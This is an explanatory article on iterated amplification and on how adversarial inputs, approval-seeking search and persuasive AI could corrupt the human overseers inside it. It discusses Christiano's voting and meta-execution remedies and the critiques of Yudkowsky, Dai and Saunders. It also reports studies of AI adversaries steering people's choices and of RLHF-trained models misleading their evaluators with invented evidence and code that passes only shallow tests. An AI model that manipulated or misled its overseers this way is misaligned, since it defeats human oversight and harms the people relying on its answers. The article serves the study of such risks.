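# Adversarial inputs to human overseers in iterated amplification, and the proposals for reliability and security amplification

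## What is iterated amplification, and why does it depend on the human inside it?

Iterated amplification is a method for training an AI system to do work that no person could do, or even check, alone. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano developed it in blog posts from 2016 onwards and tested a simplified version at OpenAI in 2018. A person answers hard questions with the help of many copies of a weaker AI assistant. A new assistant then learns to give the same answers quickly, and the person moves on to harder questions with copies of the new one. Christiano hopes the final system will be far more capable than the person and will still be trying to help.

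Iterated amplification is meant for tasks that lack a ready training signal, meaning a measure of how well the system is doing. In Go the rules supply this signal, and for labelling photographs a person can. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives two examples of tasks where neither works: designing a complicated transit system and managing every detail of the security of a large computer network. Developers often fall back on a substitute they can measure, such as users' reported satisfaction. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) says that a system optimising hard for that measure may keep up false appearances or manipulate people into high ratings. Refusing everything one cannot check also has a drawback. In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real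 solutions*, Christiano imagined an AI that defends its design for a particle accelerator with an inscrutable argument about physics. The humans can approve the design without being able to check it, or they can reject it and give up a large class of things the AI could have done for them.

### One question, three sub-questions

Amplification is the step in which a person, the overseer, works with several copies of the assistant. The overseer breaks a question into smaller ones and combines the answers. Christiano's *Capability amplification* (2016) uses the deliberately trivial example of whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water. The assistant cannot answer this on its own. The overseer has twenty seconds and asks it three smaller questions.

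| Sub-question | Assistant's answer |
|---|---|
| How does one measure solubility in water? | By how much of the substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water |
| How much table salt dissolves in a litre of water? | 360 grams |
| How much table sugar dissolves in a litre of water? | 2 kilograms |

The overseer concludes from these answers that sugar is about six times as soluble as salt. The assistant supplied every fact behind that conclusion but could not have reached it alone. The overseer chose the sub-questions and compared the answers.

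Serious tasks would be broken down in the same way, but through many more levels. OpenAI suggests that a person could divide the task of defending a network into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. Those parts would be divided again until someone only has to judge whether a particular line in a log file looks suspicious.

Trees like this grow quickly. If every question needed three sub-questions, a tree ten levels deep would require 29,524 separate answers. Distillation avoids most of this work by training a fast model on pairs of questions and finished answers until it can produce the finished answer directly. It would then reply "sugar, about six times" without breaking the question down. The overseer can use copies of this model on something harder, such as how to separate a mixture of salt and sugar, where relative solubility is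 now a single sub-question. Distillation usually loses some ability. *My Understanding of Paul Christiano’s Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (2020), a newcomer's overview that Christiano partly reviewed, states that a round is worth running only when the ability amplification adds, *a*, is larger than the ability distillation takes away, *d*.

In the 2018 paper, the two steps run at the same time. Christiano and colleagues write H for the human, X for the model in training, and Amplify^H(X) for the human working with several copies of X. At first X answers at random and the human does all the work. X then learns to copy the simplest answers, which helps the human give slightly better ones for X to learn. To save the human's time, a second model, H′, learns to imitate how the human chooses sub-questions and combines the replies. H′ then works with X to generate the answers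 that X trains on, so the human's habits influence X through H′ as well as through the finished answers. X trains only on those answers, not on the tree of sub-questions behind them, and may reach its own answers by a quite different route from the human's.

### Why everything comes back to the human

Christiano had already described the ideal behind this loop in January 2016 and called it HCH, for "humans consulting HCH". In HCH, a person answering a question may consult a perfect copy of themselves, who may consult further copies, and so on without end. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes HCH as what the loop would converge to if the model imitated the amplified system perfectly, which would take infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time.

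*Capability amplification* derives what iterated amplification would ideally produce. Let H be the human with whatever ordinary tools are available, let ∅ be an assistant that does nothing, and let a superscript plus sign stand for one round of amplification. Then ∅⁺ is the human working without help. The next round, ∅⁺⁺, is the human plus copies of ∅⁺, and since each copy is just the human again, ∅⁺⁺ reduces to H called several times. The same substitution works at every later round. Under some simple assumptions, the series converges to a fixed policy very similar to HCH, built only from H and the rule for combining calls to H.

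Iterated amplification relies on the human to set the standard of success, which game-playing systems get from the rules of the game. AlphaZero, the program that mastered Go and chess, also improves in a loop, in which a slow search finds better moves than a fast network would and the network learns to imitate the search. In AlphaZero's case, the rules decide who wins, so bad habits lose games. Christiano and colleagues stress that iterated amplification has no external objective of this kind. The human implicitly defines a good answer by how they divide questions and combine replies, which usually involves judgments of value as well as fact. A flaw in those judgments goes into the training data with no lost game to reveal it, and more accurate imitation reproduces the flaw more closely.

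Hubinger similarly concludes that the safety of HCH, the limit of iterated amplification, depends heavily on which people are in it and what policy they follow. He sees this as partly good news, because the trainers can control what those people do. This control is most useful when the trainers know in advance which situations will mislead a sensible person.

### The property that has to survive each round

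Christiano wants everyone in the tree to be "corrigible". Others had mostly used the word for narrow behaviours such as respecting an off-switch, but in *Corrigibility* (2017) he uses it as broadly as possible. There, a corrigible AI helps its users find out whether they built the right system and correct their mistakes, keeps them informed, helps them clarify what they want, and leaves them in effective control of their resources. His post *Universality and security amplification* gives a simpler definition for an agent whose only contact is through text. Such an agent is corrigible if it is honest with the person on the other end, volunteers useful information and follows instructions.

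A corrigible agent can still be wrong through incompetence, for example by misremembering the figure for salt, but it stops being corrigible if it gives a false figure to steer the overseer. Christiano made this distinction in a comment on *My Understanding of Paul Christiano’s Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda*, writing that the method is meant to avoid intentional catastrophic actions and is not really intended to avoid catastrophic mistakes.

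Christiano chose corrigibility because he thinks it tends to repair itself. An agent with only a rough idea of its overseer's preferences can still work out that the overseer would want that idea to become more accurate. If it builds a successor, it will try to build one that serves the overseer better. Christiano describes a broad "basin of attraction" in which agents that start out close enough to corrigible become more so, and small imperfections do not accumulate. He infers that one can treat failures as discrete events that knock an agent out of the basin, without tracking every slight deviation. He acknowledges that the argument is informal and concedes that if a model has to learn corrigible reasoning, the learning can fail on some inputs, and corrigibility does not adequately protect against that.

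Given such a property, the case for safety is an argument by induction. If the first overseer is corrigible, a group of corrigible agents is corrigible as a group, and a model distilled from a corrigible group is also corrigible, then every model in the series is corrigible. If a step fails in one round, the next model learns from an overseer that has already lost the property, and nothing outside the loop is there to restore it. In a reply that appears in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, a 2018 critique by Eliezer Yudkowsky, Christiano summarised the plan as constructing weak agents that do no problematic optimisation internally, combining them in a way that adds ability without adding such optimisation, and repeating the process.

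A group of corrigible copies is not automatically corrigible, even if none of them misbehaves. *Universality and security amplification* gives an example in which the overseer asks one copy what the user wants, then asks another which behaviour would be best according to those values. Both questions are innocuous, but the group is now optimising for its own picture of the user's values, and the user may no longer be in charge. Christiano accepted that good sense alone would not be enough for an overseer to avoid this. The overseer would have to understand which kinds of optimisation destroy corrigibility, which he regarded as an open theoretical problem.

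### Failing by chance and failing every time

Even a careful human is not always corrigible. Christiano distinguishes two kinds of failure, and fixing one does not help with the other.

Sometimes an agent fails at random. Christiano imagines being struck, on one day in a million, by an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. Suppose this happens to the copy answering the question about sugar, and it reports a solubility of 20 grams per litre instead of 2 kilograms. The overseer would conclude that salt is eighteen times more soluble than sugar, even though every other part of the tree worked properly. Asking several copies would expose the problem, since two are very unlikely to fail at the same moment. Reliability amplification aims to combine agents that rarely fail in this way into a group that fails even more rarely, say one day in a billion. Christiano proposed having a few copies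 deliberate and vote.

In other cases a particular input makes the agent fail every time. Christiano's example is a clever argument that convinces a copy of him to sabotage the collaboration. The same argument would convince all ten copies if each of them read it. In the salt and sugar tree, the exact wording of the sugar question could turn every copy that read it against the overseer. All the copies would then report 20 grams, and their agreement would make the false figure look more trustworthy. Voting relies on the copies failing independently, but copies of the same agent fail together when they read the same text.

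Christiano calls such an input an "attack", whether or not anybody designed it. Security amplification means combining agents into a group that is harder to attack than any one of them. His remedy here was meta-execution, in which no single copy of the agent sees the whole input. Both remedies are applied in the amplification step, so that the next model can learn from a group more dependable than its members.

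### From the 2016 proposals to the critics

Most people now read Christiano's posts on amplification as reprints, so the original dates are easy to get wrong. *Capability amplification* appeared on 2 October 2016. His posts naming reliability amplification and security amplification, each with a proposed remedy, followed on 20 and 26 October. At the time, he wrote about keeping agents "benign", meaning that they optimise in accordance with their users' preferences. In *Corrigibility*, published in June 2017, he said he should have been arguing for corrigibility all along.

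The main outside criticism came in 2018, and Christiano paid for some of it. In *Prize for probable problems* he offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed, with entries due by 20 April. He himself suspected that important parts of thinking might be too big to learn safely from a human and also impossible to divide safely, that amplification might magnify some kinds of error, and that corrigibility might be incoherent or might not survive amplification. Wei Dai received $5,000 for a post and discussion on the difficulty of learning corrigibility in small pieces. Eric Langlois received $3,000 for an argument that security amplification is harder than it seems, and William Saunders received $2,000 for clearly explaining a design constraint that would make people less optimistic about the scheme. Yudkowsky's critique followed in May.

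In the experimental paper, published that October, Christiano and colleagues tested the training loop on five toy algorithmic tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64 nodes, with a hard-coded algorithm in place of the human overseer. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained directly on the correct answers, but used about twice the computation per question. It also needed far less expert input, with tens of thousands of example decompositions instead of the tens of millions of solved examples used in direct training. These results are decent evidence that the loop can be stable when the decompositions are good, but they provide no evidence about a human overseer's weaknesses, because a fixed algorithm can't get tired or be persuaded by an argument. Christiano and colleagues also note that the experiments don't show whether humans can decompose interesting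 real-world tasks.

The posts on both remedies appeared more than a year before the criticisms they seem to answer. They can look like replies because the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, reprinted them in early 2019. By 2026 some researchers regarded the programme as a thing of the past. Steven Byrnes, in *Act-based approval-directed agents for IDA skeptics* (2026), describes it as work of the 2010s and rejects all research on humans supervising highly capable AI as a dead end. Byrnes's main complaint is that systems built this way would never become powerful enough to matter, which is a separate concern from what a dangerous question might do to the person who reads it.

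## Can a question corrupt the person who answers it?

Christiano's remedies assume that some piece of text could make a well-meaning person stop cooperating with the people they work for. He has suggested that such an attack could trick or threaten the person, exploit a bug in the interface that collects their judgments, or do something much stranger, like the image in Neal Stephenson's novel *Snow Crash* that wrecks the mind of any programmer who looks at it.

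Most of the attacks in the discussion are less unusual. An overseer might read a threat against their family and give whatever answer it demands. Another might believe a false but moving argument that the user would be better off deceived. That overseer still means well but is no longer honest with the user, and so is no longer corrigible in Christiano's sense.

### How one bad question spreads

Suppose a company asks an amplified system whether its network is secure. The overseer at the top divides the question, the copies below divide it further, and eventually one copy has to judge whether a text file on a server looks suspicious. An intruder wrote the file to convince this copy that the company deserves to lose its data. The argument works, and the copy reports that the file is harmless. The copy above sees only the word "harmless", has no reason to doubt it, and combines it with a dozen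 honest answers. The overseer then tells the company that its network is secure, although only one copy has read the file. Distillation makes the damage last, because the next model trains on the question and its false answer.

Here the false answer moves up the tree while the argument stays at the bottom. William Saunders pointed out in 2018 that a copy that has gone wrong can also try to spread the argument to other copies. It can write the argument into the sub-questions it sends down. It can also put the argument in its answer, with a note that the person at the top urgently needs to read it. The copy above will see this, because it has to read answers in order to combine them. In a tree ten levels deep, an argument that starts at the bottom must persuade nine more copies to reach the top. This is easier than persuading nine strangers, because the copies are all the same person, and whatever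 persuaded the first will probably persuade the others.

Asking ten copies instead of one does not help, because a text that makes one copy fail will almost certainly make the others fail too. If the copies failed independently, each with a 1% chance, all ten would fail together only about once in 10²⁰ attempts.

Replacing the copies with ten different people would help to the extent that their weaknesses differ, and people do disagree about most arguments. The precedent from machine learning is less encouraging. An adversarial example is an input altered, often imperceptibly, to make a model misclassify it. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah has noted that adversarial examples tend to transfer between neural networks with different designs, so a group of networks gives little more protection than one. Nobody knows whether an argument that a powerful system had optimised against one careful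 person would also work on another.

Breaking a question into pieces also removes much of what normally makes a reader suspicious. People judge a message partly by who sent it, why the sender is asking and what will happen once they answer. The copy in the example might receive only a few paragraphs and the question "Is this argument sound?", without knowing that the paragraphs came from a stranger's file on a recently hacked server. In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky recalls Christiano describing people who live for a single day and pass around the phone numbers of other agents, while nobody has any idea of the global picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after John Searle's thought experiment about a man who follows rules for manipulating Chinese characters he can't read. A person in that position can't notice that today's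 request is odd compared with last week's, or that thirty colleagues received nearly the same one.

Sending more background with each question would make dangerous questions easier to recognise. It would also give an attacker more text to work with, since the background may come from the same untrustworthy source as the question.

### Where a harmful question could come from

The simplest source of harmful questions is an intruder. Anyone who can get text in front of the system can try to write something that corrupts the people who read it, and many people can do so if the system reads documents, e-mails or web pages. Screening incoming text might catch crude attempts. Wei Dai has described an attack that would be harder to catch, in which an opponent uses an AI to search for a message that looks innocuous but leads some part of the tree to write the harmful question itself while working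 on the message. One could ignore intruders for a research assistant that works in isolation on problems its makers choose, but they are much harder to ignore for a system in general use when attackers have capable AI of their own.

Harmful text can also appear without anyone intending harm, because the system searches for answers that people like. If one candidate answer in a million gets top marks by disabling the judgment of whoever marks it, a system that writes ten candidates and keeps the best has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing such an answer. A system that writes ten million will almost certainly produce several and keep one of them, because nothing else scores as high. Christiano expects that if developers optimise anything hard enough for a person's approval, they will reach a point where that approval no longer makes sense, and he adds that a model trained to imitate the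 person inherits the same weaknesses.

Christiano and Dai have discussed whether the design could avoid this kind of search. Christiano suggested that keeping the trained model close to an imitation of the overseer could limit how far it searches for high ratings. He thought this might help but would be tricky, and that the overseer's weak points would need fixing anyway. Searching many actions for the one with the highest rating is a good algorithm, and a system that never uses it will lose to systems that do. Amplification also magnifies whatever searching the individual people already do. Dai answered that a search run by the overseer would probably be safer than one run by the training process. An overseer knows the situation that calls for a search and can decide how many candidates to try and how to avoid producing one that exploits a flaw in the evaluation. In reinforcement learning,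 where a program tries actions and repeats those that earn reward, the search can't make these judgments, so the designer has to set every precaution in advance.

The choice of training method also affects a system's incentive to exploit its overseer. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR AI, separates a system's ability to exploit its helpers from its incentive to do so. It rates systems that learn from a model of human approval as having medium ability and high incentive. Systems that only imitate also have medium ability, but their incentive is low because training them to copy a person's answers does not reward fooling that person. The paper rates ability as high for the version of iterated amplification that trains by imitation. Training by imitation therefore removes much of the pressure to exploit the overseer, but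 the system could still do so very effectively if the pressure came from somewhere else, such as a search inside the tree.

Finally, a copy may encounter a harmful question by chance. If one question in a million were harmful and the questions were independent, the ten-level tree of 29,524 questions would have about a 3% chance of including a harmful one. A fifteen-level tree, with more than seven million questions, would have a 99.9% chance. Saunders argued, without these numbers, that the more copies a problem needs, the more likely one of them is to become corrupted.

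Assuming independent draws overstates the risk for some trees and understates it for others, because questions in the same tree resemble each other. A tree about sugar may contain no dangerous questions, while a tree about moral philosophy or blackmail may contain many. The rarity of dangerous questions also gives no protection once somebody is searching for them. Christiano therefore prefers to measure an agent's security by how hard it is to find a harmful input rather than by how common such inputs are.

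### Yudkowsky's version: people who live for one day

Yudkowsky's objection combines search with very weak overseers. Each person in the tree works for at most a day, because training from examples requires a great many examples, and month-long tasks would produce too few. Yudkowsky also understood Christiano to want agents that start out less intelligent than an average human. He doubted that any number of people with an IQ of 90 and one day to live could understand advanced mathematics well enough to keep a system that uses it aligned with them.

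Yudkowsky could see one way for such a crowd to produce something cleverer than its members, which was to run a huge search, like a genetic algorithm, for whatever they approve of most. But he expected that anything much smarter than these people, if trained to get high approval scores from them, would by default hack them, since they "are not secure systems". This could happen without any malice in the searching system, because an honest solution and a message that overwhelms the reader both earn a high score, and for a hard problem the message may be much easier to find.

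Christiano agreed with much of this in his reply. He accepted that aligned people can carry out an unaligned optimisation, and that this would put the proposal "back to square one". He thought the real disagreement was about how far thinking can be divided into parts, and hoped to settle it by finding simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky made different predictions and running the experiments.

In the discussion below the critique, Christiano also objected to the size of the gap the argument assumes between ordinary people and a vastly superior system. He argued that developers would have a very intelligent AI before they had an extremely intelligent one, and could use the first to oversee the training of the second. Christiano thought the overseer would be smarter than the model in training if amplification works, and could still be only a little less smart if it fails.

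This reply makes the overseer seem less like a lone, confused person facing a superintelligence. The assistants could check a suspicious claim, look for gaps in a proof, or warn the overseer not to open a message. But they learned from the same overseer and may share the overseer's weak point. If they do, even a larger team will not notice an input that exploits it.

Yudkowsky himself recognised that the objection also has less force against pure imitation. The idea in Christiano's proposal that most interested him was that an exact imitation of a decent person would be just as decent, which is not true of a system trained to maximise that person's approval. Christiano did not want to rely on perfect imitation because he did not think it was plausible. He hoped instead to train imitations that make plenty of mistakes but never carry out problematic optimisation, with a smarter overseer inspecting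 the weaker model's reasoning.

### Can an adversary steer people's choices?

So far the argument has used imaginary inputs. In the closest laboratory test of the search problem, *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (2020), Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan trained AI adversaries to push people towards choices that the adversary had picked in advance.

In their simplest experiment, each participant repeatedly chose between a square on the left of the screen and one on the right. After every choice, a smiling face meant a reward and a sad face meant none. Before each choice, the adversary secretly set whether each square would give a reward. Its goal was to get people to choose one square, the target, as often as possible. To make this difficult, the researchers required it to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole task, so it could not simply reward people for choosing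 the target.

Training the adversary on real people would have taken far too long, so the team first used records of 484 people playing an ordinary version of the game to train a neural network to predict each person's next choice from what had happened to them so far. The adversary then practised against this simulated player and earned a reward each time the player chose the target. The team then tested the adversary on 157 new people, recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. They chose the target 70% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected from equal rewards.

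The researchers found that the adversary used a simple method. It tended to place a reward on the target square when the person was about to choose it. It used up the other square's rewards when the person was unlikely to pick that square, so most of those rewards went unseen. Both squares were assigned rewards equally often, but the target seemed much better to the participants. A person who examined any single round would have found nothing deceptive in it.

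Two features of the study bear on iterated amplification. First, the adversary was given no description of how people learn. In a separate test against a standard learning algorithm, it reached 73.4% without information about which algorithm it faced, about as well as an earlier attack whose designers had that information. Second, the weakness it found in a model of people also existed in people, though the effect was smaller. The simulated player chose the target 76.4% of the time, compared with 70% for the humans. Iterated amplification also contains a model of its human, called H′ in the 2018 experiments, so a system that found a way to exploit H′ might have found a way to exploit the overseer.

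Dezfouli and colleagues got similar results in two other tasks. In one, people had to respond to some signals and hold back on others while an adversary tried to induce mistakes. In the other, a game about sharing money, they trained one adversary to serve its own interests and another to bring about a fair outcome. The same ability to predict and steer people would therefore serve a helpful assistant or a hostile one.

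### Pictures that mislead machines and people

Adversarial examples, first known as a weakness of image classifiers, can also influence people who see them only briefly. For some years people had seemed immune, since a network might label an altered picture of a vase a cat while any human could see that it was still a vase. In 2018 Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues at Google made images that fooled several networks at once and showed them to people for less than a tenth of a second before covering them with a random pattern. The participants had to choose quickly between two categories, such as cat and dog, and the alterations shifted their choices in the direction the researchers intended.

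The time limit matters because people can usually name the object correctly when they look longer. *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks*, a paper on artificial vision, takes this as a hopeful sign that slower visual processing, in which later stages feed back to earlier ones, may be part of what protects people. A very brief glimpse probably allows only one quick pass of information through the visual system, without this feedback.

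Later work complicated this explanation. Google DeepMind (2024) described experiments, published in 2023, in which Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues altered one picture in two ways. A network that had correctly classified the original as a vase confidently called one version a cat and the other a truck. Participants then saw the two versions side by side and had to say which was more cat-like. Neither looked anything like a cat, and people typically said their choice felt arbitrary. But they picked the version altered towards "cat" more often than chance would predict, with no time limit and even when the alterations were very slight.

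The experiments show that people can respond to an optimised pattern without knowing it. A person asked afterwards whether anything had influenced them would have honestly said no, which limits how far we can rely on overseers to report their own corruption. But these results fall far short of showing that an image can turn an overseer into a saboteur. The effect appeared because people had to choose between two pictures when they saw no good reason to prefer either, and anyone free to answer "it's a vase" would have done so.

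### Approval and persuasion by language models

An overseer in Christiano's scheme reads text, so experiments with text are more relevant than those with squares and vases. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues ran something close to a small test of Yudkowsky's objection in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Participants had three to ten minutes to judge whether an answer was right. Some answers were about a long passage of text, and others were computer programs.

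After the training, the models were better at convincing the participants but no better at the tasks. The rate at which participants accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programs. Without being asked to, the models had picked up habits such as selecting or inventing supporting evidence and writing faulty programs that passed the simple tests a hurried person would run. The models in the study are now old, and its setting favours the sceptics, since the participants had only minutes and no assistants. But the study is still a good demonstration that ordinary training for approval can cause the problem.

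In 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published three experiments in *Science* in which 76,977 participants talked with 19 language models about 707 political issues. To measure persuasion, the researchers compared how far people agreed with a political statement after a model had tried to persuade them with how far a separate group agreed without such an attempt. Extra training for persuasion raised the models' effect by as much as 51%, and instructions about how to persuade raised it by as much as 27%. Using a bigger model or tailoring the message to the individual mattered less.

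One of their training methods closely resembles the search that worries Christiano. At each turn the model drafted several replies, and a second model, trained on earlier conversations, picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. The most effective strategy was to fill the conversation with factual claims. The team checked more than 466,000 of these claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Accuracy fell because the second model selected replies only for persuasiveness.

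In a study from early 2026, Thomas Costello and colleagues asked whether a model persuades people of true things more easily than false ones. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o argue for or against a conspiracy theory in conversations with 2,724 Americans who were unsure about it. A version of the model without safeguards raised belief in the theory about as much as it lowered it, which weakens the hope that truth has a built-in advantage within a single conversation. More reassuringly, a later conversation that corrected the false claims undid the new beliefs, and telling the model to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote a conspiracy theory.

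An overseer who relies on AI assistants would also read their explanations, which can mislead. In experiments with manipulated explanations of AI recommendations, people moved towards the decisions that the manipulators had chosen, often without noticing anything wrong with the explanations.

All these experiments found shifts in choice or belief. The argument about amplification assumes a much more drastic effect, in which an input makes a person reliably work against the people they were helping. No participant in any of the studies is known to have become a saboteur, and the effects are averages, so many participants hardly changed. Ethical approval for an experiment that tried to produce the full effect would also be hard to get. An attack that completely corrupts a careful overseer every time remains conjectural.

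The smaller effects are still a problem for a tree of copies, for two reasons. First, voting amplifies an error that each copy makes more than half the time. If some input made each copy give the wrong answer with a probability of 70%, the figure for the target square in the first experiment by Dezfouli and colleagues, a majority of nine copies would give the wrong answer about 90% of the time. Second, an honest copy with a false belief can also do harm, because it passes that belief up the tree like any other answer. Christiano would call this second case a mistake rather than an attack, but the company with the insecure network would be harmed either way.

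It is hard to say whether the experiments overstate or understate how easily a real overseer could be manipulated. Their participants were mostly members of the public with little at stake and no warning, while a real overseer would be chosen for good judgment and briefed about manipulation. But the adversaries also worked under tight limits. One had to hand out equal rewards, others could change an image only slightly, and the language models had one short conversation each. The experiments did not test a far more capable system with a detailed model of one particular overseer and millions of attempts. The evidence makes it likely that such a system could move an unaided person a long way on questions where that person has no firm view. It is much weaker evidence on whether the system could make them abandon deeply held commitments.

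### Can careful reasoning catch what intuition misses?

Dai and Shah argued about this in 2018, before most of the experiments. Dai had compared people to machine-learning systems. A network can behave well on familiar inputs and badly on unfamiliar or adversarial ones, and he saw no reason to expect human judgments of value to be different. He had previously thought of people as software with bugs in rare corner cases, but the comparison led him to think they might behave sensibly only in a small, hard-to-define region of possible inputs, and badly all around it. Some of the damage he had in mind was lasting change in what people value, but the comparison applies equally to a single corrupted answer.

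Shah thought the comparison was weaker than it looked because a person, unlike an image classifier, can stop, reason explicitly, and notice that they are in a strange situation where their first reaction may be worthless. Shah fully expected quick, intuitive judgments to go badly wrong outside familiar environments, but did not think it obvious that explicit reasoning would fail too. People have used explicit reasoning successfully in circumstances very unlike those in which the human mind evolved, whereas the adversarial examples that fool neural networks are extremely close to the networks' training images.

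The experiments support part of Shah's case. Elsayed's participants erred when they had no time to think, and those who chose between two altered vases were guessing. A participant in the game with the squares might have done better by keeping a written record, though a record of the rewards they received would have been as lopsided as their memory. The persuasion experiments are harder to reconcile with Shah's case, because their participants acquired false beliefs through explicit reasoning, or at least through reading arguments and replying to them. The models persuaded them mainly by making more claims than anyone could check in the time available.

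Dai anticipated this in his answer. He granted that intuition and reasoning can check each other, and that a person often feels confused when they disagree. But both can be wrong in the same direction, as when somebody reasons towards what they already want to believe, or a person can trust one so strongly that it overrides the other. Explicit reasoning might eventually reach the right answer, given enough time and friendly people to talk to, but the copies in Christiano's tree have at most a day. Dai thought reasoning could be wrong for long stretches before reaching the right answer, and that perhaps only a small fraction of people would ever reach it.

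He thought this safety mechanism works well enough against other people much of the time, but doubted it would survive an opponent with far more power to optimise. Even human persuaders sometimes get past it, and he gave cults, conspiracy theories and Nazism as examples. These come closer than any laboratory result to the complete corruption the argument supposes, since they turned ordinary people against longtime neighbours. But they took months or years of propaganda, social pressure and fear, which a single question to a single reader can't supply. Shah replied that on balance he agreed that extremely persuasive but wrong arguments probably exist, though he still thought the case was less clear than for neural networks.

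Dai added a difficulty that remains even when the mechanism works. If an overseer finds an argument compelling but also feels that something is off, the safe decision is unclear. Rejecting every argument that causes unease would mean rejecting some true and important ones, and a copy deep in the tree, which can't see why anyone asked the question, has little to help it tell those from the rest.

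## Why do errors grow across many calls, and can voting stop them?

An amplified system could fail even if nobody asked it a dangerous question, because it consults thousands of copies and each call carries a small risk of random failure. The voting in Christiano's reliability amplification can make errors extremely rare if the copies fail independently and can recognise a good answer. Recent experiments with language models suggest that copies meet these conditions on some tasks and fall far short on others.

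### How a small error grows

Suppose an overseer makes ten calls to the assistant, and each call has a 1% chance of failing. The chance that all ten succeed is 0.99^10, or about 90.4%. If a single bad answer spoils the result, the overseer fails about 10% of the time.

Larger trees need much more reliable copies. If each call has a 0.01% chance of failing, a tree of 10,000 calls fails about 63% of the time, and the ten-level tree with 29,524 answers fails about 95% of the time. To bring the ten-level tree's failure rate below 1%, each copy could fail only about once in three million calls.

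Distillation makes the group's failure rate the starting rate for each new copy, so with ten calls per round, the rate grows about tenfold each round. If the first copies fail once in a million calls, the next copies fail about once in 100,000, and after six rounds the system fails more often than it works.

Christiano thought this problem applied mainly to systems trained by imitation. In reinforcement learning, if rewards range from 0 to 1, an overseer who fails 1% of the time changes the average reward for an action by only about 0.01, so a well-trained model would still avoid anything the overseer normally rates as terrible. But a designer who chooses imitation to reduce the incentive to exploit the overseer needs another way to deal with the growing errors.

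The assumption that one bad call spoils everything is pessimistic. If a copy misremembers the solubility of salt, the overseer may notice, or the figure may not affect the answer. It is more reasonable to assume this for the failure Christiano had in mind, where a copy tries to do harm and picks the most damaging answer.

### Three copies and a vote

In the simplest version of Christiano's proposal, three agents drawn from the same source discuss a single decision, and each proposes an action. They then hold an approval vote, in which each agent can endorse any number of the three proposals. The system picks at random among the proposals with the most approvals.

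Christiano's definition treats each agent as a random draw. With probability 1 − ε, the agent behaves well on every input. With probability ε, the agent is bad and may do anything, including the worst thing possible. Whether an agent fails therefore depends on the draw, not on the question.

The group chooses a good action if all three agents are good, but probably chooses a bad one if two or three are bad. The chance that at least two are bad is 3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³, which simplifies to 3ε² − 2ε³ and is very close to 3ε² when ε is small. If ε is 1%, that chance is about 0.03%, or once in 3,400 decisions.

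The remaining case, with exactly one bad agent, has probability about 3ε. Ideally the two good agents approve each other's proposals and reject the third. If they can't tell the proposals apart and the system has to choose at random, it picks the bad one a third of the time. A third of 3ε is ε, which is no better than using a single agent. Voting therefore helps only if the good agents can recognise each other, or at least recognise a good action.

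Suppose the overseer makes ten calls and protects each with its own vote. Each protected call fails about 3ε² of the time, so the ten together fail about 30ε² of the time. This is smaller than ε only when ε is below 1/30, or about 3.3%. Above that, errors grow from round to round despite the voting. The table shows the failure rate over three rounds, assuming that the vote works perfectly whenever at least two agents are good and that distillation copies the group exactly.

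| | No voting, starting at 1% | Voting, starting at 1% | Voting, starting at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one round | 9.6% | 0.30% | 7.0% |
| After two rounds | 63% | 0.027% | 13% |
| After three rounds | over 99.9% | 0.0002% | 39% |

In practice, the middle column would stop falling at some point. Christiano noted that errors added by training and occasional human failures both put a lower limit on the error rate.

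### What the vote depends on

Engineers already use voting to make ordinary computers more reliable, for example by running a calculation three times and taking the majority answer. Christiano warned that his version of voting is much more delicate, and that the problem is impossible to solve without further assumptions.

All the working computers agree on a calculation because it has one correct result, but many questions put to an overseer have no single correct answer. Three sensible people might give three different sensible answers when asked what a company should do first to secure its network. Christiano imagined a question with 99 good answers and one bad one, and agents that choose among the hundred at random. If agents with good answers have no way of agreeing with each other, the vote count does not distinguish the bad answer from the good ones. Adding voters does not help, because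 even with a million of them, each answer, including the bad one, gets about 10,000 votes and the failure rate stays at 1%.

An approval vote helps because an agent can endorse a good answer that it would not have thought of itself. But the agents' judgment will sometimes fail. Suppose one bad agent fools the other two one time in ten. The error rate per call then falls from 1% to about 0.3%, but a series of ten calls still fails about 3% of the time, which is worse than the original 1% for a single call. The designers could add layers, treating each group of three as a single voter in a larger group of three. If the agents are fooled equally often in every layer, getting the failure rate for ten calls clearly below 1% takes three layers, or 27 agents per call. Christiano thought that, realistically, each vote would cut the error by some constant factor, as in this example, and he regarded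 the reduction to 3ε² as roughly the best case.

The agents also need roughly equal abilities. If the bad agent is a malicious superintelligence and the others are friendly humans, Christiano thought the humans would probably fail, since the superintelligence would dominate any discussion. Even if it could not get its own proposal adopted, it could choose between the other two, and would support the one with a flaw too subtle for its author to notice. Agents of equal ability can counteract this by favouring the better proposal. Copies of one model normally meet this condition because they have the same abilities.

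Voting protects decisions less well when they depend on one another. Suppose three good agents each have a different plan for repairing the network over a week. They vote, and the first step of one plan wins. If the agent with that plan later fails, the other two can't take over because they don't know the remaining steps. Christiano's solution requires the agents to turn their private plans into a shared one that any of them could continue. It would also work if any two agents shared a plan, provided the third could judge between them if they later disagreed.

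### Paying for reliability with ability

Voting requires extra copies of the agent, and it also leaves each copy less time to think about the question, because the copy has to criticise two other proposals and defend its own. Reliability amplification therefore raises reliability but lowers ability, while capability amplification, the ordinary step of combining many calls, does the reverse. Christiano needed some mixture of the two that improves both ability and reliability.

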